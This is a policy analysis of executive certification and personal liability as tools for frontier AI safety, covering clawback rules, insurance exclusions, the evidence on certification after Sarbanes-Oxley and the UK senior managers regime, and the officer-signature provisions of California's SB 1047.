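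Both rules apply only when a company restates its accounts, though, which severely limits their use for AI safety. Suppose a model helps an attacker damage a water-treatment plant, and the developer's chief executive had certified a misleading safety report. If the company had counted its revenue correctly, it has nothing to restate and she keeps her bonus. Rule 10D-1 also excludes shares an executive receives simply for staying at the company and shares a founder has owned from the start. These may make up most of an AI executive's wealth.

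### Deferred bonuses at British banks

British banks must hold back part of a senior manager's bonus for several years. They can cancel the part they have not yet paid, which is called malus, and can claw back money they have already paid. Cancelling is much easier because the bank still has the money and does not have to sue someone who may have spent it.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 | UK bank rules |
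|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | Any restatement that corrects a material error | Misbehaviour, a material error or a serious failure of risk management |
| Who can lose pay | Chief executive and finance chief | Executive officers, including former ones | Senior managers and other staff who take significant risks |
| Pay at stake | A year of bonuses and share-based pay, plus share profits | Excess incentive pay from three years | Bonuses, paid or unpaid |
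| Who recovers it | The SEC | The company | The bank |

In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers roughly in half, to four years, and let them receive the first instalment after one year instead of three. The clawback period remains at least seven years from the award, and the bank can extend it to ten while an investigation is open.

Abarca's case shows why the shorter deferral matters. TSB's migration failed in April 2018, but the regulator did not fine him until 2023. Under the new timetable, a senior manager who was awarded a bonus in early 2018 could have been paid all of it by early 2022. A bank that acted quickly could have frozen the payments while it investigated, but one that waited for the regulator's findings would have had to ask for the money back. The regulators made the change to help London compete for staff, and it probably does,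 but it also means that bonuses are paid sooner, after which they are harder to recover.

A failure of risk management is enough to trigger the British rules, so they would suit AI developers better than the American ones. An AI company could hold back a third of an executive's bonus for five years after each major release, and cancel it if a serious incident revealed a risk that her certificate should have mentioned. British banks must also make their staff promise not to insure or hedge against losing deferred pay, and an AI company would need the same promise for the threat of cancellation to be effective.

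### Insurers' doubts about AI

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for several kinds of policy, including D&O insurance. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A D&O policy with this exclusion would be nearly useless to the chief executive of an AI developer.

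Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage, not executives' decisions. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. Such failures are hard to insure partly because one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

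In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover catastrophic AI losses, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also discloses rising costs for directors and officers (D&O) insurance, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

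Companies have to describe such risks to investors, and lawyers tend to describe them as broadly as they can, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic's executives lack cover. Other companies preparing to sell shares face similar questions. *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026) reports an insurance executive's advice that brokers should help these companies assess their cover well before the offering.

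If AI exclusions spread, executives would face more personal risk, but in an arbitrary way. A solvent developer could still indemnify its chief executive for an honest mistake, so losing the insurance might not affect her. She would need the insurance if a disaster bankrupted the company. That is close to the "perfect storm" that Black and his co-authors described, and the people who run AI companies are often rich enough to be worth suing. But much of their wealth is in shares of the same company, which would by then be worth very little.

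### When the harm or the gain is too large

A financial penalty cannot take more from a person than they have. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes the same limit for companies as AI's "judgment-proof problem". Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company could pay, greater damage does not increase its expected losses, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra harm. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is far more than any company could pay, let alone any individual.

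The profit from launching may outweigh the penalty long before that limit. Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026) reports that the listing could value the company at $2 trillion. An executive who owned 1 percent of a developer worth that much would hold $20 billion in shares. If launching a model three months early raised the company's value by only a tenth of a percent, she would gain $20 million, compared with the expected personal cost of $1.26 million in the third row of the table. If the chance of discovery and attribution were 6 percent, an uninsured penalty would have to be about $333 million to cancel out her gain.

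Her shares also give her a reason to be careful, because a disaster could make them worthless. For many risks this may restrain her more than any fine. But her shares expose her only to the company's losses. Suppose she cares only about money and a disaster would wipe out her $20 billion. She gains on average by taking the extra $20 million as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cost the public $16 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $16 billion, while all the shareholders together gain $2 billion from the early launch.

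Real executives also care about their reputations and whether people get hurt. Prison is a threat even to a billionaire, but laws like section 906 allow it only for signers who knew the statement was false.

Friedman proposes that other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, each in proportion to how risky it is. Victims would have more money to claim, and the companies would have a reason to watch one another. The scheme would increase the signing executive's personal risk only through her shares, but her competitors might start asking what she had checked.

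### The case for cover

The strongest reason to let others pay is that capable people may otherwise refuse the job. Black and his co-authors note that fear of liability has long been a leading reason candidates turn down board seats, and that too much of it can make those who accept overly cautious. When directors' insurance became harder to get, Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies limit directors' liability and by extending indemnification. The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986) reproduces the bill, whose synopsis describes the insurance as a "relatively standard condition of employment".

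In a companion paper, Black and colleagues observe that markets and politicians have restored directors' protection whenever something threatened it, and they suggest that this arrangement is justifiable. A law that left AI executives without any cover might therefore not last long. The executives most willing to sign without protection might also be those who think least about the risk, or those so rich that the penalty hardly matters to them.

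Cover for legal costs is the easiest kind to justify. An innocent executive may need to spend several million dollars on lawyers to prove her innocence. If her company is insolvent and has too little insurance, she may have to settle a claim that she would have defeated in court, a situation Black and his co-authors call "can't afford to win". A signer who expects an investigation to ruin her whatever it finds has no extra reason to check her facts.

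Cover for the penalty is harder to justify, since the point of a personal penalty is that the person pays it. British rules ban such cover, and banks there still find chief executives. This suggests that an industry can manage without it, although the fines have been small compared with the executives' pay. Companies might respond to a ban by raising salaries, and shareholders would then bear some of the cost. But a higher salary weakens the incentive less than an indemnity does. The executive receives the salary whether or not she checks the test results, so she still loses money if she signs carelessly and a regulator finds out.

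## What is known about whether personal certification changes behaviour

Researchers studying whether executives respond to penalties and clawbacks have mostly looked at how share prices moved when American executives first had to sign certifications, and have done much less work on what the executives did.

### The 2002 order as an experiment

The SEC's order of June 2002 covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and roughly 690 of them had to respond by 14 August. Executives signed on different days, so researchers could check whether each company's shares moved when its own executives signed.

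This method is called an event study. The researcher estimates how the shares usually move with the market and subtracts the expected return from the actual one:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the return on the company's shares that day and M is the return on the market. The constants α and β describe how the two have moved together in the past. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1 percent and the shares rise by 2 percent, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent, or 80 basis points. Any one company's abnormal return may reflect unrelated news, so researchers average abnormal returns across many companies.

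Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react when executives signed, or when other companies missed the deadline. One likely reason is that the companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. Haslem concluded that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad", according to Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*. He also said certification brought costs without much benefit, but share prices alone cannot establish that, because they do not show whether executives checked their accounts more carefully.

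Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found the opposite. On average, shares rose more than expected at companies whose officers certified by the deadline. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell the shares also narrowed, which suggests that dealers worried less about trading with people who knew more than they did. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, had used Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, or counted revenue aggressively. This pattern makes sense, because a signature should reassure investors most where they have the most doubts. But shares in suspect companies had presumably fallen far during the scandals, and some might have recovered that August anyway.

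Banks are a useful test because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of their loans. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 bank groups covered by the order, all of which certified. On the day a bank certified, its shares gained only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than expected, which could have been chance. But when the first two banks certified, on 31 July, shares in the others rose too, perhaps because investors now expected every bank to sign. Adding the returns for 31 July to those for each bank's own certification day gives an average gain of 0.85 to 1 percentage point.

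The next 25 largest bank groups, which the order did not cover, had no unusual gains on those days, so a general rise in bank shares is an unlikely explanation, although these banks were much smaller. Many banks also filed a quarterly report on the same day as their certificate, so investors might have been reacting to the report. Hirtle looked separately at the 15 that had not, and their gains were at least as large. The result still depends heavily on 31 July, when most of the sample moved together.

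Over the following five quarters, analysts' profit forecasts also converged more for the 40 banks than for the comparison group. Hirtle suggests that certification may have reduced uncertainty for some time. By then, however, the comparison banks also had to certify, so the requirement no longer distinguished the two groups.

Griffin (2003), working with David Lont, measured the size of price movements regardless of direction. The SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley and the filing of companies' first certificates all coincided with larger movements than in earlier years. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. He and Lont argue that Bhattacharya and his co-authors made an effect harder to detect, partly because they did not allow for profit announcements that fell on the same days. But WorldCom went bankrupt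 in July 2002, and comparisons with calmer years may not fully remove the effect of that summer's turbulence.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Share prices at 688 companies | No reaction | Profit announcements may have hidden an effect |
| Chang and colleagues | Share prices and dealers' spreads at companies that certified on time | Gains, especially at suspect companies | Those companies might have recovered anyway |
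| Hirtle | Share prices at 40 bank groups, with 25 others for comparison | Gains of 85 to 100 basis points | Depends heavily on one day |
| Griffin | Size of price swings compared with earlier years | Larger swings | Other shocks that summer |

All four studies measure what investors thought. If one chief executive spent six weeks checking the accounts and another signed them unread, investors who couldn't tell the difference would have reacted the same way to both. The order also applied mostly to reports that companies had already published, so it could do little to change how staff prepared them.

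Griffin and Lont count 631 companies that met the August deadline, but only 334 of the companies' certificates had satisfied the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day. The others needed more information or analysis. Many companies seem to have filed in a rush, though a badly completed form does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

### Did reporting improve after Sarbanes-Oxley?

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002, American companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting estimates, such as assuming that almost every customer would pay. But they did more to inflate them through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify accounts improved in this second way, because the research really was cut and the sales really took place. These decisions may hurt shareholders more than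 optimistic estimates would.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies which certified their accounts before the law required it were less likely to manage their earnings upwards. It suggests that compulsory certification may make other companies more credible, but this does not follow from the finding. Companies with honest accounts have the least to fear from signing, so they would be more likely to volunteer even if signing changed nobody's behaviour. Once every company has to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes the honest ones.

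The effect of the signature is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act also created a new body to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work auditors could sell to their clients, and strengthened audit committees. Prosecutors were pursuing well-known executives at the same time. If accounts improved in 2003, any of these could have been responsible. The 2002 order at first required only a group of large companies to certify, which allowed a comparison with smaller ones, but the SEC extended certification to all listed companies on 29 August, only two weeks after the main deadline.

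India provides a slightly better comparison, because its Companies Act of 2013 made certification compulsory for annual accounts but not for quarterly results. A company that earned 1.98 billion rupees may be tempted to report 2.01 billion, and if many companies do this, too many reported profits will have zero as their second digit and too few will have nine. After the Act, this pattern largely disappeared from annual profits but did not diminish in quarterly profits, as one would expect if certification worked. But the Act also made many companies change their auditors regularly, and auditors examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so certification may not be the cause.

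Legislators could make it easier to tell whether certification changes behaviour by introducing a rule in stages. If the rule applied to the largest companies two years before the others, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the size threshold. This would work better for banks than for frontier AI developers, which are too few to form two useful groups.

### The British evidence

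British researchers face a similar problem, because the Senior Managers Regime applied to all banks at once. The main official study, the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), combined surveys and interviews with the regulator's own data. Among respondents, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had led to meaningful improvements in the industry's behaviour.

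These figures measure perceptions, and the respondents were answering a regulator that could fine them. The PRA acknowledged that surveying the firms it regulates called for some caution. The question also concerned the whole industry, so a manager could say yes without having changed anything. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of about 1,500 firms. The sample size is probably the smaller problem, since surveying all 1,500 would not have made the answers more candid.

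An independent body, the Banking Standards Board, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. This evidence is better in one respect, because the employees were judging other people's behaviour. But the survey covered a wider group of staff over time, so part of the increase may reflect who answered. The survey also had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and memories of the financial crisis and public pressure could have changed leaders' behaviour without the regime.

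The PRA found some more concrete changes, with firms describing better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities and better compliance training. Better handovers are a modest change, but they could matter if a new head of technology would otherwise not learn about a faulty system.

The evidence on pay is less encouraging. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported cutting a responsible person's bonus after nearly 400 serious incidents. However, the data did not confirm that the Senior Managers Regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Separate pay rules had already been in force for several years.

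The Treasury asked for views on the regime in 2023 and received 83 responses, which it summarised in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. More than two thirds of respondents said the regime had achieved its aims. Several worried that regulators had brought so few cases that some managers no longer expected any action against them. The respondents were banks, trade bodies, law and compliance firms, academics and members of the public. Those with a strong opinion or a commercial interest had more reason to respond. Like the PRA's surveys, the responses are useful for finding problems in the rules but cannot show how much harm the regime has prevented.

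### No outcome studies on Qualified Persons

Qualified Persons have certified European medicines for decades, but nobody appears to have published a study of whether their signatures reduce the number of defective batches. Researchers have little to compare certified batches with, because regulators are unlikely to let a company release uncertified ones as an experiment.

In the United States, a company's quality unit must approve or reject each batch, but the law does not require a specialist with the Qualified Person's credentials. Researchers could compare recall rates there with Europe's, but any difference would be hard to interpret because factory inspections and defect reporting also differ. They would learn more by counting the batches that Qualified Persons refuse to certify and finding out what was wrong with them. Companies presumably have some of this information in their batch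 records but have little reason to publish it.

For now, the case for Qualified Persons is based on how the job works. Their power to block a sale plausibly helps them catch mistakes, but nobody knows how many of those a good quality department would have missed without a personal certificate.

### Answering for the process or the result

Psychologists can test accountability more directly, because they can choose at random who has to answer for a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability does not reliably make people think harder. It works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments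 that they were right.

One advantage of a standing duty to certify is that executives know about it before the work begins. But a chief executive who has already announced a launch date may use the weeks before signing to build a case for launching. Managers at Morton Thiokol faced similar pressure before the Challenger launch, when they knew that NASA, their customer, wanted to launch.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people must answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or only for how it turned out (outcome accountability). The British reasonable steps test is a form of process accountability, while the American rule that makes executives return excess bonuses after any restatement depends entirely on the outcome.

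The studies that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed mostly favoured process accountability. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), people who had put money into a failing product were less inclined to invest more in it if they had to account for how they decided. People who answer only for results may keep investing in the hope of rescuing their original decision.

A longer experiment by Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) had different results. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups were more accurate than the group accountable for neither, and accountability for accuracy worked better than accountability for process. The gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their process were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those accountable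 for both did well at both forecasting and sharing knowledge.

Outcome accountability probably worked better in the tournament because forecasters made many predictions and soon learned whether they were right. A manager who releases a new product once a year gets much less feedback. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, she may have been careful or just lucky. Judging her checks as well as her results would reduce the role of luck, provided the evaluator knows enough to tell a serious check from one that is only well documented. The stakes in these experiments were also small compared with an executive's career, and none of the experiments tested a legal certificate.

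### The retracted study of signing first

For several years, the best-known evidence about signatures was a study by Shu and colleagues (2012), which seemed to show that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. The proposed explanation was that signing first reminded people of their morals before they had a chance to lie.

The paper described two laboratory experiments and a field test at a car insurance company. Customers reported their mileage, and a lower figure could mean a cheaper policy. Those who signed at the top of the form appeared to report driving about 10 percent more. Government agencies adopted the idea, which cost almost nothing to try.

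In 2020 a group that included all the original authors reported that it could not reproduce the effect. The group found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat, with 1,235 participants, of one of the original laboratory experiments. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the insurance study. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, but in these data a customer was about as likely to have driven 50,000 miles as 10,000. The journal retracted the paper that September. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in the data from one of the laboratory experiments.

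The retraction removes the evidence for putting the signature at the top. It does not show that signing is useless, because the study mainly compared two places to sign. To test whether making a promise helps at all, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had about 21,500 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for money, most of them after taking one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no clear effect, so the wording apparently matters. However, the players had just read a short promise about their own behaviour. A chief executive who signs the same certificate every quarter, about work done by thousands of other people, may react differently.

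### Side effects

Recruitment seems to have suffered less than many British firms feared. Most told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from hiring people with the skills they needed. Some had trouble attracting senior staff from outside finance, particularly in information technology, although other industries were competing for the same people. Critics had also feared that firms would replace managers with people from similar backgrounds, but the PRA lacked the data to test this. The PRA surveyed firms that had filled these roles, but not candidates who had turned them down.

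In the United States, Wang (2010) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, finance chiefs at companies that disclosed weak internal controls were more likely to lose their jobs. This is partly what the law's supporters wanted, because a board that learns about poor controls has good reason to replace the person in charge. But the risk of dismissal also gives finance chiefs a motive to avoid finding weaknesses, or to describe them as minor.

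Better compliance could also protect executives from the consequences of misconduct. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore examine two opposing theories about what happens when laws become stricter in *The certification effect of new legislation*. People may expect more of companies and demand action after misconduct, or they may be reassured that companies must meet tougher rules. If the second theory is right, a chief executive could more easily keep her job after a failure because her company had followed an official procedure.

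Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found that American companies took fewer risks after Sarbanes-Oxley than comparable companies abroad. They invested less, including in research, and held more cash. The study covers the whole Act, so certification may have played only a small part. The fall in investment also doesn't show that executives became too cautious, since some of the projects they gave up may have been bad ones. Some of this caution would be welcome for a product that could cause a disaster.

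The cost of certification is easier to measure than its effect on behaviour. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects its 2026 proposals to cut the cost of complying with the British regime by about 53 percent, or £229.9 million a year, which implies that firms now spend roughly £430 million a year. Some of that money goes on annual certificates for staff below senior manager level, which a law aimed at a few AI executives would not need to require.

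There is little systematic evidence on whether blame falls on middle managers. In the four and a half years to October 2020, firms reported to the PRA 16 breaches of its conduct rules by senior managers and 104 by certified staff below them. There are many more certified staff than senior managers, so these counts don't show that firms prefer to discipline junior people. In the Kraft Heinz case, the SEC penalised two executives below the chief executive. Lower-level signers can therefore take the blame, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

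A subtler unfairness may come from the references that British firms must exchange when hiring for senior and other important roles. Firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on file, and employees worried about receiving one. If a single mistake can block someone's next job, staff have a reason to hide mistakes from the executive who has to sign.

### How strong the support is

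| Claimed effect | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Investors trust certified reports more | Share price studies of the 2002 order | Mixed, but better for banks |
| Signers check more carefully | Surveys of British firms, and accountability experiments | Suggestive |
| Companies make fewer false statements | Accounts before and after Sarbanes-Oxley | Weak, because many rules changed at once |
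| Regulators can hold individuals to account more easily | About 70 percent of PRA supervisors said the regime helped | Moderate, though from the regulator's own staff |
| Signers stop unsafe products | No outcome studies of Qualified Persons | Unknown |
| Executives become too cautious | Investment after Sarbanes-Oxley | Weak |
| Middle managers take the blame | Individual cases | Very weak |
| Paperwork increases | Regulators' cost estimates | Strong |

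The evidence for the costs is therefore stronger than the evidence for the benefits, partly because hours and forms are easier to count than disasters that did not happen. Weak evidence of a benefit doesn't mean the benefit is small. If certification prevented one bank failure in twenty years, the savings could cover the cost of all the paperwork, but surveys and share price studies would probably not detect the effect.

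Researchers know least about whether a signer will stop a dangerous release, which is the effect that matters most for AI. A law could require companies to report each time an executive refused to sign or delayed a launch to investigate a problem. Researchers would learn more about how signers behave from even a few years of these reports than from another survey asking signers whether the rules work.

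## The officer's signature in California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each frontier AI developer to sign a statement about the company's safety work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, SB 1047, that February. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August. The final version still required the officer's signature, but the amendments had changed both the statement to be signed and the penalty for lying in it.

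### A forecast and a report

The early versions asked developers for two different statements. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The California Legislature's text of 8 April defined this as being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis "under penalty of perjury" to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

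A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model but needed safeguards such as a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Every year its chief technology officer, "or a more senior corporate officer", had to sign a certification that the company was complying.

The first statement was a forecast about a model that did not exist yet, while the second was mostly a report on what the company had done. The April text required the forecast to be made under penalty of perjury but did not specify who had to sign it. For the annual report, it specified which officer had to sign but did not mention perjury.

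The forecast also depended on a comparison with existing models. A developer could make it if the new model would be no more capable than one that was plainly harmless or one that already had a positive determination. A company a year behind its rivals might have qualified, but one trying to build the world's most capable model could hardly have done so, because it would have had nothing to compare the model with. It could try again after training, when it had test results.

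### The perjury dispute

Critics focused on the forecast. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it, "under the specter of perjury", even though researchers were unsure what existing models could do. It thought developers might face a felony charge if someone later misused a model in a way they had been unable to predict. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, also considered the forecast impossible.

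Before training a model, a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that the model was safe, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing. The committee expected that most developers could not make this determination and would then train their models with the safeguards in place. The analysis was replying to the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who had misread the bill. They called the requirement a catch-22, arguing that a developer would have to test a trained model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train the model until it had declared it safe. *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, made a similar mistake when it said that developers would need to certify their models before training began.

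The claims became more alarming as the bill advanced. In a letter organised by the startup incubator Y Combinator, dozens of founders warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *Lies and deception*, an article attacking the campaign against the bill, quotes Wiener's reply that this was "categorically false". Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer who sincerely believed a certificate was true would not have committed perjury, even if the model later proved dangerous.

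Wiener was right about unforeseen misuse. The bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error in a pre-training forecast, as long as they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the safeguards were in place. But the knowledge requirement offers less protection than it seems to, because under California's Penal Code, flatly stating something without knowing whether it is true is equivalent to stating a known falsehood. Sincere belief is still a defence, so the rule mainly threatens people who sign without having formed a view. That might have included an executive who signed a forecast only because the company's lawyers had put it in front of her.

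### The forecast disappears

During the spring, legislators renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it easier to obtain. By 5 June, under the California Legislature's text, the exemption required "reasonable assurance" from a developer that its model would not have a hazardous capability, but not "full certainty or practical certainty". The text also changed "shall" in the April version to "may" in the provision on deciding whether a model qualified, so developers who did not want to make a forecast could ignore the exemption.

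The same text added the words "under penalty of perjury" to the clause on the annual certification, so a chief technology officer who lied about compliance now risked prosecution. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted with approval the Chamber's catch-22 argument, which the Senate committee had rejected in April. The Assembly committee also saw little sense in exempting any model this large. The critics got rid of the forecast they had attacked, but the bill became stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol, assess the model's risks and have an officer certify compliance.

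Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the firm behind the a16z interview, objected to perjury again in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The forecast had been removed, so the firm turned to the officer's certificate, which still contained some judgements about the future. The officer had to describe the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that the model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm conceded that perjury required wilfulness and knowledge of the facts. But it argued that such imprecise statements would force officers to guess which risks to include, and that an officer who left out a dire but unlikely outcome could be prosecuted. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, making the certificates less informative.

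The danger of prosecution was probably small. To convict an officer who had called a risk remote, a prosecutor would have to prove that she did not believe it, perhaps by finding an email telling a colleague the opposite. The prediction about long lists is more convincing, because companies already give investors long lists of risks. But the threat of perjury would be only part of the reason, since a company that expects lawsuits after an accident already has a motive to mention every risk in advance.

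The firm also complained that developers would have to certify the risks of their products before selling them. Under the committee's text, the first certificate was not due until 30 days after release.

### What the August amendments gave up

Wiener announced another set of amendments on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that they removed the penalty of perjury and changed "certifications" of compliance to "statements". Developers would send these statements to the state's Attorney General, because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that the statements would have had less legal weight. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*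 (2024) counts the removal of perjury among the significant changes Wiener made before the final votes.

| Version | Forecast about the model | Officer's report on compliance | Express penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Developer can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | Annual | On the forecast before training |
| 5 June | Optional, with "reasonable assurance" | Annual | On the forecast and the report |
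| Committee text, 18 June | None | Annual, with a description of the officer's checks | On the report |
| As passed, August | None | Within 30 days of first use, then annual, with a description of the officer's checks | None |

Perjury was the only penalty in the bill aimed specifically at the person who signed, so removing it was a large concession on paper. It probably mattered less in practice, because the penalty applied only to officers who lied or who signed without having formed a view. An officer who checked carelessly but sincerely believed the statement would not have committed perjury. Calvin adds that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still have covered the statements. Prosecutors might therefore still have been able to charge an officer who lied, but they would have needed another law that fitted the case.

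The other important change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the committee's June text, a developer's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. An officer who certified compliance was therefore vouching, at least indirectly, for how the model would turn out. Reasonable care is a standard for the company's conduct. Calvin says the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

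Suppose a company thoroughly tests whether a model can help with biological weapons and finds nothing worrying. Six months after release, someone finds a way to get dangerous instructions out of it. The officer's statement that the company took reasonable care could still be true. To judge it, a court would consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully staff followed it, how rigorously they investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison could have made the standard too easy to meet if the whole industry tested badly, although the bill made none of these factors conclusive.

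### The statement in the final text

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled bill sets out the officer's duties. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign, so a company could choose the executive closest to the engineering or its chief executive.

The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer made the model available to the public or began using it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. If a company began using a new model internally on 1 March to write code for its other products, the officer would have had to sign by 31 March, even if sales did not start until June. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take reasonable care over its safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But release did not depend on the signature, so the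 officer could sign weeks after customers had started using the model.

The officer then had to sign a new statement every year as long as the model, or a version that the developer controlled, stayed in commercial or public use. A modified version did not need its own initial statement if the developer had filed one for the original model. A company could fine-tune its model with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill, and release the result without a new signature until the next annual statement.

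The most original requirement was that the statement describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and the contact details of any outsiders the company relied on. The Assembly committee added this in June, and it remained after the August amendments. The bill did not set a minimum amount of checking, but an officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to disclose that or lie. Executives who sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates use a fixed text and do not have to disclose anything comparable. Under a rule like SB 1047's, Carlos Abarca would have had to tell the board at TSB that he was relying on a letter written before the tests were finished.

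The public might never have seen these descriptions, because the officer's statement would have gone only to the Attorney General, though developers would have had to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports. Under earlier versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have published a summary of what it found in the certifications.

The signer also had little to lose personally. The developer had the duty to file the statement, so the company would normally pay any fine. The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer signed a false statement that caused neither, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order against the company.

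The bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. It expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, and Calvin explains that those who did so could face civil penalties. The bill contained no equivalent prohibition for the officer, who might be describing the same tests.

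### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the way the bill selected models by size and training cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

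Newsom did not mention the officer's signature when he vetoed the bill. The perjury clause had been removed more than a month earlier, so we can infer little from the veto about whether he would have accepted it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom then convened a group of experts. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, also from Wiener's office, credits their recommendations as the basis for SB 53, which Wiener took through the legislature the following year. SB 53 did not require an officer's signature.

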